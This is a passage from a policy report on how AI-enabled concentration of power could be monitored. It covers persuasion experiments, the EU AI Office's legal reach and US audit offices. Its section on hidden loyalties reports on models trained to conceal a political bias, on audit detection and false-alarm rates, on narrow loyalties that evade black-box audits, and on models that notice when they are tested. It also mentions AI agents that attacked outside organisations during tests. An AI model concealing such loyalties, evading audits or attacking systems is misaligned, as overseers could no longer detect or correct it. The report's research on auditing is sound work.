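The institutes' staff know how to measure what a model does. But how much power a model gives someone depends mostly on things outside it, such as who can change its instructions and whether anyone can stop them. Political scientists and lawyers have more experience with those questions.

### What evaluators do well

Evaluators are good at estimating how much of a model's test score could be due to chance. Suppose they want to know whether a ministry's chatbot favours the governing party. They write 400 questions about the parties' policies and mark each answer against fixed rules. If 120 answers are slanted, the rate is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. A rise to 33 percent the next year could easily be chance, so a careful monitor would not accuse anyone on that basis.

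That margin covers luck in the choice of questions, but not whether the questions capture political favouritism. The second issue is construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. A benchmark might borrow its questions from a school competition that bans calculators and therefore uses convenient numbers. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers.

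Bean's team, which included staff from the UK institute, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the institutes' own tests may be better. A benchmark can also be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity.

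AI-enabled concentration of power is harder to measure than hacking. Evaluators don't need a theory to tell that a model has broken into a test network, but a minister can escape a check on their power without any single event that an evaluator could score.

### The persuasion study

The UK institute has already studied how AI changes people's political views, which shows that evaluators' methods can extend to people as well as models. Its researchers ran the study with several universities and published it in *Science* in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, then rated their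 agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

On average, the models shifted people's opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

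Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. Telling them to rely on facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. Model size mattered less, with a tenfold increase in the computing used for training adding about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point, although many people worry about AI that tailors political messages to individuals.

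The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers had another AI model check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the increase in persuasiveness, since telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models that give a lot of information may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

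Persuasive AI could either concentrate power or spread it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors could gain an advantage from privileged access to the best training methods. But they also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by using a second model to choose its replies. An opposition party with little money might be able to do the same.

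The effects may also be smaller outside an experiment. The participants were paid, and AISI acknowledges that it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, detailed political conversations with a chatbot. Distrust can also make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an American experiment in which ChatGPT corrected people's misconceptions about economic policy. A short warning that it was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28 percent. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI outperformed a group of human persuaders that included world-champion debaters.

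A monitor could use such experiments, but it would also need other evidence. If a benefits ministry ran a chatbot, evaluators could measure how far it shifted claimants' views on welfare reform, but they could not tell from the experiment who had told the chatbot to raise the subject, or whether anyone outside the ministry could make it stop.

### How reliably can testers find a hidden loyalty?

A successful test for a hidden loyalty could show that a model treats one person or government differently from others, and roughly when. It would not show who had arranged this, or whether it was deliberate. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that Grok 4 was found in July 2025 to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which developed the model, said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of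 its own origins. Evaluators could measure how often it happened, but to check xAI's explanation they would need its training records and probably interviews with its staff.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that systematic political slant is fairly easy to detect. The US center measured one kind in its evaluation of DeepSeek. A loyalty that a model conceals is much harder to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

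The agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of runs, or 58 percent with the most useful extra tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all the tools was only 22 percent. Unlike a real inspector, the agent had advance notice that there was something to find. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. Tools that examine the audited model's internal workings helped in some cases, but tools that prompted it in many different ways gave the best results.

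A test's false alarm rate also matters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an auditing agent that flagged the model in 56 percent of its audits of maliciously altered models, at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1 percent of its audits of harmless ones. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 models a government used had a hidden loyalty, and that the same rates applied. The agent would flag about 6 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so most of the models it flagged would have no hidden loyalty. If it did not flag a model, the chance that the model had a hidden loyalty would fall only from 1 percent to a little under half a percent.

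Those rates are rough because they come from eight altered models and five harmless ones. The agent also had the data used to alter the models, which a developer might not give an outside tester. For now, a monitor could use such tests to decide which models to investigate further, but should not use them to certify that a model is loyal to nobody.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. Auditors detected the loyalty more often when they knew who the politician was, but detection remained low overall. Political scientists could therefore help by listing the people who would gain most from a loyal model. Evaluators could then make the same request on behalf of someone on the list, such as a defence minister, and on behalf of a comparable person, and see whether the model treated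 them differently. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends matched comparisons of this kind, though it notes that some models can detect when they are being tested.

### What a test of the model cannot show

Suppose two countries' border agencies use identical copies of a model that recommends which travellers to admit. In one country, the interior minister can change the model's instructions overnight. In the other, a court must approve any change, officers can reject a recommendation without risking their jobs, and an independent inspector reads the logs. Every test of the model would give the same result in both countries. The difference in power comes from who may instruct the system, reject its recommendations, inspect it and replace it.

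Evaluators could still check whether the software enforces the written rules. A regulation might require two signatures for any change while the system lets one administrator make it alone, and people who test computer security know how to look for that. They are less likely to know whether the second signatory would dare to refuse the minister, because that takes judgement about how the government works in practice.

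### How V-Dem measures democracy

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects such judgements for 182 countries and publishes them as numbers. Some of what it measures is a matter of record, but much of it requires judgement, such as whether a government obeys court rulings it dislikes. According to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), more than 5,000 country experts have contributed. They are usually academics or other professionals with specialist knowledge (V-Dem, *Organization Management v16*).

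For each V-Dem question, about five experts independently rate a country in a given year. They may use the same scale differently, so a strict expert might give a country 2 and a lenient one 3 for the same situation. V-Dem's statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, partly from cases that several of them have rated. It gives less weight to less reliable experts and produces an estimate with a range of uncertainty. V-Dem's *Methodology* page advises readers that if the ranges for two years do not overlap, the difference is not just measurement error. However, the model may treat an expert who notices something before everyone else as unreliable.

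V-Dem then has to combine different aspects of democracy. Its index of electoral democracy has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, the right to vote, and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average, so a strong score can make up for a weak one. The other half is the product of all five scores, so a zero on any component makes that half zero. A country that scored 0 on clean elections and 1 on everything else would get 0.375 overall.

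A monitor would also have to choose between averaging and multiplying its scores. The right to refuse an AI system's recommendations may be of little use if nobody can inspect the system, because officials would not know when to refuse. That is a reason to multiply the scores for refusal and inspection.

### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Some political scientists doubt that expert ratings are reliable enough to show a decline in democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at indicators that require less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade, whereas measures based on expert ratings showed one. They suggested that the experts might be biased, or that leaders might be weakening democracy in ways that are harder to count. They could not rule out a real decline, but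 thought the existing evidence did not justify claiming one.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias in a survey of 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. A random half of the experts were asked about the world before their own country. On a scale from 0 for a substantial decline to 1 for a substantial improvement, they rated the trend in their country's democracy at 0.31 on average. The other half gave an average of 0.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts who were asked about the world first did rate the trend in their country's restaurant quality significantly lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71 for the other half.

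The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Most of the researchers also work on V-Dem, and only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part. The effect of question order may also be too weak to reveal the effect of reading bad news for years. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) examined 19 waves of surveys about American democracy and found no sign that V-Dem's experts were more pessimistic than others, though they could not test Little and Meng's theory directly.

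Expert bias could be a bigger problem for a monitor of AI power concentration than for ratings of elections. Anyone can compare experts' ratings of an election with the official results, but no government publishes how many AI recommendations its officials refused. People who study the dangers of AI may also be more worried about it than other experts, because people often choose the subject out of worry. A monitor should therefore combine expert ratings with counts that other people can check.

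### An example of an indicator

One such count is the share of AI-dependent decisions made with systems that one office can alter alone. It could cover policing, border control and benefits, where a government has a lot of power over individuals. The country and figures in the example below are invented.

The denominator is the number of decisions that depend on AI in these three fields in a year. A decision depends on AI if software makes it, or if an official follows the software's recommendation without recording independent reasons. The numerator is the number of those decisions that come from a system that one office can alter without the consent of a body outside its minister's control. Altering it could mean replacing the model, rewriting its instructions or changing the score at which it flags someone.

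| Field | All decisions | Decisions that depend on AI | Decisions from systems one office can alter alone | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 500,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | Interior ministry's data office |
| Border control | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 900,000 | Interior ministry's data office |
| Benefits | 4,000,000 | 2,600,000 | 600,000 | Benefits agency |
| Total | 6,500,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,650,000 | |

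The indicator is 1.65 million divided by 4 million, or 41 percent. The interior ministry's data office alone controls the systems behind 1.05 million of these decisions, or 26 percent of the 4 million. A monitor should publish this second figure too, because if a hundred local offices each controlled their own system, the main indicator could reach 100 percent without any of them having much power.

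The denominator can also mislead. Suppose the benefits agency starts using AI for another million of its existing decisions, through a system that no office can alter alone. The indicator would fall to 33 percent, although the interior ministry's data office would have lost no power. The monitor should therefore also report the numerator as a share of all 6.5 million decisions, which would stay at 25 percent.

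To calculate these figures, the monitor would need several kinds of data, and no one profession could supply them all.

| Data needed | Where it comes from | Who would supply the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems in use and the number of decisions each handles | Departments' registers and system logs | Evaluators |
| Whether decisions really depend on AI | A random sample of case files | Evaluators |
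| Who is allowed to alter each system | Laws, contracts and internal rules | Lawyers |
| Who can alter each system in practice | User accounts and technical permissions | Evaluators |
| Whether a body whose consent is required can really refuse | Past refusals, interviews and expert ratings | Political scientists |

The published inventories have too many gaps to provide the first of these, so the monitor would need the right to see departments' own records.

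Evaluators could estimate the error from sampling case files. If they read 400 randomly chosen benefits files and found that 260 of the decisions, or 65 percent, depended on AI, the true share would probably be between 60 and 70 percent. If the proportion of AI-dependent benefits decisions controlled by one office stays the same, this uncertainty would change the main indicator by only about one percentage point.

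They could also measure how much an alteration matters. With a copy of the border system, they could run 1,000 old visa applications through it, change its instructions as the data office might, and run them again. If three recommendations changed, the office would have less power over those decisions than the indicator implied, but if 300 changed, the monitor would have a good reason to ask who had approved the last alteration.

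The lawyers' work could affect the result far more than the sampling error. Suppose the data office needs an independent privacy commissioner's approval to change the border system, but can bypass the commissioner in an emergency. The figures above were calculated as if this approval were no real check. If the lawyers decided the emergency power was narrow enough for the approval to count, the 900,000 border decisions would leave the numerator and the indicator would drop from 41 to 19 percent.

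Even then, the commissioner might have approved every request for ten years. This could mean that the requests were reasonable, or that the commissioner was afraid of the minister. Political scientists could interview the people involved and ask several experts to independently rate how free the commissioner is to refuse. They could adjust for strict and lenient experts, as V-Dem does. If the experts still disagreed, the monitor should publish both 41 and 19 percent and explain the disagreement.

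The indicator would still count a delayed benefit payment and a deportation as one decision each. Publishing the three fields separately would help a little, but the monitor might also need a separate count of the most serious decisions, such as detention and deportation. Otherwise, millions of routine benefits decisions could hide a small office's control over who gets deported.

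## Can the EU AI Office monitor states' use of AI?

No single government could silence an EU monitor as easily as ministers could silence the UK institute or the US center. The EU AI Office, the obvious candidate, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under the EU's AI Act. It can demand evidence that the national institutes can only request. But nearly all of its powers apply to companies. The Act leaves supervision of ministries and police forces mostly to national authorities and does not cover military and intelligence uses of AI.

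### Part of the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) put it inside the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, and made it follow that department's annual management plan. Its officials come from the department's existing staff, and the EU's Digital Europe Programme pays its operating costs. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act's current text, every reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission.

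The founding decision also requires the office to speed up the development and use of AI in Europe, so its staff would monitor the dangers of a technology they also promote. But the same decision requires them to follow how AI markets develop and watch for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models. A study of who controls the most powerful models on the European market would fit those tasks fairly well.

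*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it requires the EU to give the office adequate resources. The amount still depends on the normal budget procedure, so the new clause doesn't guarantee that the office will get them.

### Powers over companies

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. An inquiry usually begins with a request for documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. Developers must then provide access or face a fine, according to *Article 92*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

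This access can go further than any the UK institute is known to have received. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may include the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were trying.

The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. In urgent cases it can block a model before formal proceedings begin. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US government could still tell an American company not to cooperate, as it did when it asked developers to withhold models from the UK institute. But a company that refused to cooperate would risk losing its sales in the whole European market,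 which would cost it more than losing the British market.

Some of these powers could help the office monitor AI-enabled concentration of power. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the office could argue that a secret loyalty in a widely used model is such a risk and ask to inspect the model's training. The office would find it harder to justify asking which customers received a model early, because it may demand only the information it needs to check a developer's compliance with the Act.

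### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers concerns AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests in summer 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

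The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might also point out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The developers would presumably reply that they had intended the tests to stay in closed environments.

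The outcome matters to a monitor because the strongest models may spend months inside a company before release. If the exemption covers everything a company does with a model during that time, the office could learn little about executives using the model to gain an advantage. If the Commission's broader reading prevails, the office might be able to ask about internal use. Either way, the investigations are about companies, and the Commission has announced no similar inquiry into a government's use of AI.

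### The national-security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including a private contractor working for an army. The article also protects member states' powers over national security more generally.

The legal basis for excluding national security from the AI Act is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes it "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission's 2021 draft exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by ECNL, a civil-society group that wanted to clarify and limit the exemption. Slovenia, which was chairing the governments' negotiations, added national security later in 2021. The governments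 kept it in their joint position of December 2022, while the European Parliament's text of June 2023 mentioned only military purposes. The final agreement largely follows the governments' position, but exempts only systems with an exclusively military, defence or national-security purpose.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, although the research exemptions in the same article mention both. A developer that sells its model across Europe therefore probably still has to meet the Act's obligations for that model, even if an intelligence service builds a secret system on it. The office could examine the model but not the service's system. It probably could not examine a model that a developer made for one intelligence service and never put on the market.

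### One face-recognition system with two users

Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system to a national police force, and the country's intelligence service then starts using it on the same cameras. The Act applies to only some uses of the same software.

| Use | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police search recorded footage for a robbery suspect | Yes | This is law enforcement |
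| Police scan a live crowd for a murder suspect | Yes, with especially strict rules | This is law enforcement in a public place |
| The intelligence service tracks a suspected spy | No | The only purpose is national security |
| Police officers run the system for the service's spy investigation | No | The purpose matters, not who employs the officers |
| The service uses the system to help police find a burglar | Yes | The purpose is now law enforcement |

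According to Recital 24, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the Act, a company that sells a system for both policing and national security must make the system comply with the Act. An intelligence service may still use that system for national security without following the Act's rules for users.

The police have to leave records when they use live face recognition. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. National authorities then report every year to the Commission, which publishes combined figures without sensitive operational details. This is one of the few places where the Act requires the Commission to publish data on how states use AI. But if a government moved its most controversial searches from the police to the intelligence service and described their purpose as national security, the published figures would fall even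 if the cameras scanned as many people as before.

### How far can a government invoke national security?

A government does not have the final word on what counts as national security. On 6 October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on two groups of cases about mass surveillance. In one, *Privacy International*, a British charity had challenged a law that let ministers order telecoms companies to give intelligence agencies their customers' communications data in bulk. Britain argued that the treaty put the matter outside EU law. The court disagreed because the law imposed duties on the companies, and EU privacy law already covered how they handled data. It also ruled that EU law did not allow such general and indiscriminate transfers.

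The other ruling, *La Quadrature du Net*, concerned French and Belgian surveillance laws. The court held that a state's measure is not exempt from EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. It accepted that a state could make companies keep everyone's communications data for a limited time if the state faced a genuine and serious threat, present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body could review the order. The court also set conditions for software that searches such data for suspicious patterns, including that a person must re-examine each match before the authorities take action against anyone.

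In the same ruling, the court described threats to national security as activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. In a 2022 case involving the Irish police, it refused to treat even particularly serious crime as equivalent to such a threat. A government would therefore have a weak case for excluding a system it used against burglars or peaceful protesters, and a much stronger one for excluding a system that tracked only foreign spies.

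The rulings help less when a state conducts surveillance without imposing duties on companies. The court distinguished this from making companies process data, and treated it as mainly a matter for national law. The AI Act goes further by excluding national-security uses even when a company carries them out. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this contradicts earlier EU case law and suggests that a future ruling might realign the two. That is possible, but the 2020 rulings interpreted existing privacy laws and did not oblige the EU to regulate every use of AI that it could. The court seems more likely to interpret the exclusion narrowly than to strike it down.

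The same Verfassungsblog post notes that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that other laws may limit the exclusion's effect. EU data protection law can still apply when a state makes a company process data. The European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from EU law, also applies to intelligence agencies.

However, people can't challenge a system they don't know about. The British government admitted in 2015 that it had been collecting bulk communications data, which gave Privacy International something specific to contest. If an intelligence service never acknowledged its face-recognition system, the AI Office would have no right to inspect it and check whether its purpose was really national security.

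### What the Act covers in ordinary state use

The Act still covers much of what governments do with AI. It bans some practices outright (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). For example, authorities may not predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of their personality, or build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack.

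The Act allows other uses but classes them as high-risk. The list reproduced by SpringLex includes AI lie detectors for immigration authorities, systems that assess whether a traveller is a security risk, and systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers must test and document these systems, and the authorities that use them must assign competent people to oversee them.

Before using most high-risk systems, a public body must also assess their effects on people's rights. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed, and how people will oversee it. A monitor would want similar information about decisions that people can no longer block, although a public body assessing its own plans may be too optimistic.

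The public body must then record its use of the system in an EU register, with a summary of the assessment. But entries on law enforcement, migration and border control omit the summary and go into a non-public part that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, criticises the Act's exemptions for security authorities and warns that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity". Outsiders will find it hard to check for such policing while the entries are secret, though the Commission could at least count the entries.

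National authorities do most of the enforcement. The main ones are market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules.

| Rule | Who checks a ministry or police force | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | National market surveillance authorities | Mostly since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties | National market surveillance authorities, usually the data protection authority for police and migration | From 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
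| Rights assessments | The same national authorities | From 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| EU register | The Commission runs it, and national authorities enforce the duty to register | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
| Access to documents for national rights bodies | Bodies such as equality authorities, through the market surveillance authority | Since 2 August 2026, but with few high-risk documents to request yet |

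The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The article on the register kept its original date, but it depends on the postponed rules that define which systems are high-risk. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use before December 2027 comply, unless someone significantly changes a system's design before then. The original Act set the 2030 deadline, but the postponement means it covers more systems. A ministry that starts using a benefits system in November 2027 could operate it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

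The amendments also mean that rights bodies now have to get documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain missing material from the supplier or the ministry where necessary. This could help a small equality body that has trouble getting answers from a large company. But it could also cause delays if the authority is reluctant to press another part of the same government. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask for information directly.

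Suppliers can still decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, much as American agencies decide which of their AI uses are high-impact. They must register such a system, but the amendments removed the field for summarising their reasons, so ordinary readers of the register cannot see the reasoning. Authorities can request the full assessment.

### The AI Office's role in state use

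The AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a welfare ministry used an assistant that OpenAI had built on a GPT model, the office would supervise OpenAI, and a national authority would supervise the ministry. The office could enter OpenAI's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff, but it could not use these powers on the ministry, which would only be a customer.

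This would change if the ministry developed its own general-purpose model and built the assistant on it. The Act treats a public authority that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name as a provider, so the office would apparently supervise the ministry as both provider and user. But there are exceptions for systems that police and border authorities provide and for high-risk systems in the courts, which are among the state systems a monitor would most want to examine.

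Under the amendments, the national market surveillance authority must assist the office if an inquiry requires access to a public authority's data or AI system. The office could therefore see how a company's product works inside a ministry, but only if the inquiry concerns obligations that the office enforces.

Penalties are also weaker for states. Each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined under the Act. If a country does not enforce the Act at all, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. Such cases often take years, so they are better suited to a government that has refused to set up an authority to enforce the Act than to one misusing a particular AI system.

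### Would the office be a good host?

The office's remit is its biggest weakness. It could monitor how companies control their models, but it has no general duty to examine how governments use them. EU legislators could add a duty to report on civilian uses. Including intelligence services would be much harder, because governments would cite the treaty, which can be changed only if every member state consents.

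The AI Office has much better access to information about companies than about states. Once authorities start filling in the non-public part of the register, it would give the Office information about states that journalists cannot see. But the register would not include contracts, usage logs or an explanation of who can change a system's instructions.

The office is more independent of any one government than a national institute is. The treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments, and only the European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign. But national governments nominate the commissioners, and the Commission needs those governments' support to pass laws, so it might hesitate to criticise a large country whose vote it will soon need. The office's head also has no special protection from the Commission.

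Under the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, checks how EU institutions use AI, including agencies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex. The AI Office would therefore not have to judge the Commission's own AI, which avoids one conflict of interest. But a monitor in the office would depend on another body for evidence about the EU's own executive.

When the office finds that a company has broken the rules for AI systems, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty. The Commission must also review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and report to the European Parliament and the governments. These duties make the office's publishing more regular than the US center's, but none requires a report on AI power concentration. For high-risk AI in policing and migration, the Commission must consult the national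 authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing anything that could endanger security, so the authority can object but cannot veto the disclosure.

The Commission as a whole probably has more of the necessary expertise than the AI Office alone. The office can appoint outside technical experts, and other Commission staff have published an annual report on the rule of law since 2020. The report covers corruption, courts, the media and other checks on power in every member state, and staff have used it to criticise governments by name. Together, the two groups could examine both a court's independence and the software its judges use.

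Monitoring could begin with an annual count drawn from both the public and secret parts of the register. The count could cover how many high-risk systems each country's authorities use and how many of those come from the same supplier. These totals would be unlikely to reveal a police operation, so the Commission could probably include the secret entries. The first useful count could not appear before 2028, and later counts would still miss many older systems until after the 2030 deadline.

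## Are audit offices and legislative researchers better placed?

The national audit offices in the US and UK already examine how government departments use AI, and neither government can dismiss the head of its audit office. Both offices have legal rights to government records, which the UK institute and the US center lack. But they know much less about testing models than the institute and the center do, and US auditors have trouble getting access to intelligence agencies. Legislatures also employ researchers who explain technology to their members, though these researchers usually work from material that others are willing to share.

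### The US Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress created it with the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 to strengthen its control over spending, as the think tank R Street Institute notes in *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process*. GAO has since moved beyond bookkeeping, and most of its reports now evaluate whether a programme works and whether an agency is following the law.

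GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Congress, not the president, can remove the comptroller general, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites one of a few listed reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that someone whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the comptroller general could not order budget cuts. That limit would not hinder a monitor, which only gathers and publishes evidence. The court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, concerned the executive branch and does not obviously threaten GAO.

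Agencies must give GAO the information it needs about their activities. If an agency holds a record back, the comptroller general can write to its head, who has 20 days to explain. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and the president, and after another 20 days it can sue.

GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An administration that ran an AI surveillance programme as counterintelligence could therefore keep GAO out of it. The president or the budget director can also block a suit over some internal deliberations and law-enforcement files by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. The CIA restricted GAO's access so much that GAO gave up auditing it in the early 1960s. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies must generally cooperate with GAO but may withhold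 material on sensitive subjects such as covert action.

Suing has not worked well either. In 2002 a judge dismissed GAO's case for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing to bring it. Congress passed a law in 2017 confirming GAO's right to sue, but a lawsuit is still slow and politically difficult. In practice GAO relies on agencies handing over records because they expect trouble from Congress if they refuse.

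### What GAO has found about AI

GAO began checking the federal AI inventories well before they grew to thousands of entries. In an audit published in 2023, it compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official guidance and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen of those agencies needed to correct or complete their inventories.

Three of its later audits show what it can find and what it tends to look for.

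| Audit | What GAO examined | Main finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration, 2026 | Whether the agency had published its inventories | It published none for 2021 to 2024 | The agency published its first in March 2026 |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 2026 | How the tax agency manages its AI | Gaps in staff skills and unreliable inventory entries | The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations |
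| Generative AI, 2025 | Use and problems at 12 agencies | Generative AI uses at 11 of them rose about ninefold in a year | GAO made no recommendations |

The Small Business Administration listed seven AI uses in its first inventory and told GAO that they were "not close to full implementation", according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) explains that between 2021 and 2023 the agency's officials thought they had nothing to report. They may have been right, since the seven uses were still at an early stage. But the public could not have known whether the agency had no AI or had failed to report it. GAO could ask the agency, but it was slow, and its report came about five years after the first missing inventory.

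GAO found that entries in the IRS's inventory of AI uses were not always reliable, and that a shortage of skills could substantially affect the agency's plans to expand its use of AI. It told the IRS to introduce proper quality checks and make clear to its offices that they should list every use. These findings matter for monitoring because the IRS can seriously harm individuals, and because an inventory is of little use if offices do not know what to include.

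The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory requirement, so GAO had only 11 inventories for its study of 12 agencies that use generative AI. GAO could still question the department about its difficulties with the technology. In 2022, GAO had also reported on a preliminary Pentagon list of 685 AI projects and pressed the department to improve how it counts them. An auditor can therefore learn something about AI use in a department that publishes no inventory.

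In another 2026 audit, on how agencies buy AI, officials told GAO they struggled to find data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals. The agencies did not regularly collect or share lessons from earlier purchases. Such an agency may not notice that it has become dependent on one supplier, or that a contract lets the supplier change the model without asking.

None of these audits covers who can change a system's instructions or whether an official can refuse its recommendations. They mostly cover good management, such as complete lists, trained staff and sensible purchasing. This focus reflects what Congress asked for and what the rules require of agencies. GAO could ask harder questions under the same legal powers, but I would be surprised if agencies accepted the resulting recommendations as readily as the IRS accepted advice on training.

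### Who will lead GAO next?

Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended on 29 December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, previously GAO's chief operating officer, became acting head the next day, according to GAO's *Acting Comptroller General of the United States*. She has all the legal powers of the post until the Senate confirms a successor. CREW, a watchdog group, explains in *One of the last remaining checks on presidential power is leaving office* that only the outgoing comptroller general may legally choose the acting one. This is a valuable protection because a president who wants to control an agency often starts by installing a friendly acting head.

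The permanent appointment is less secure. A commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate votes. The president does not have to choose from the commission's list. CREW fears that President Trump could compromise GAO this way, and the R Street Institute thinks Congress should reform the process. As a precedent, Congress already appoints the director of its budget office without involving the president.

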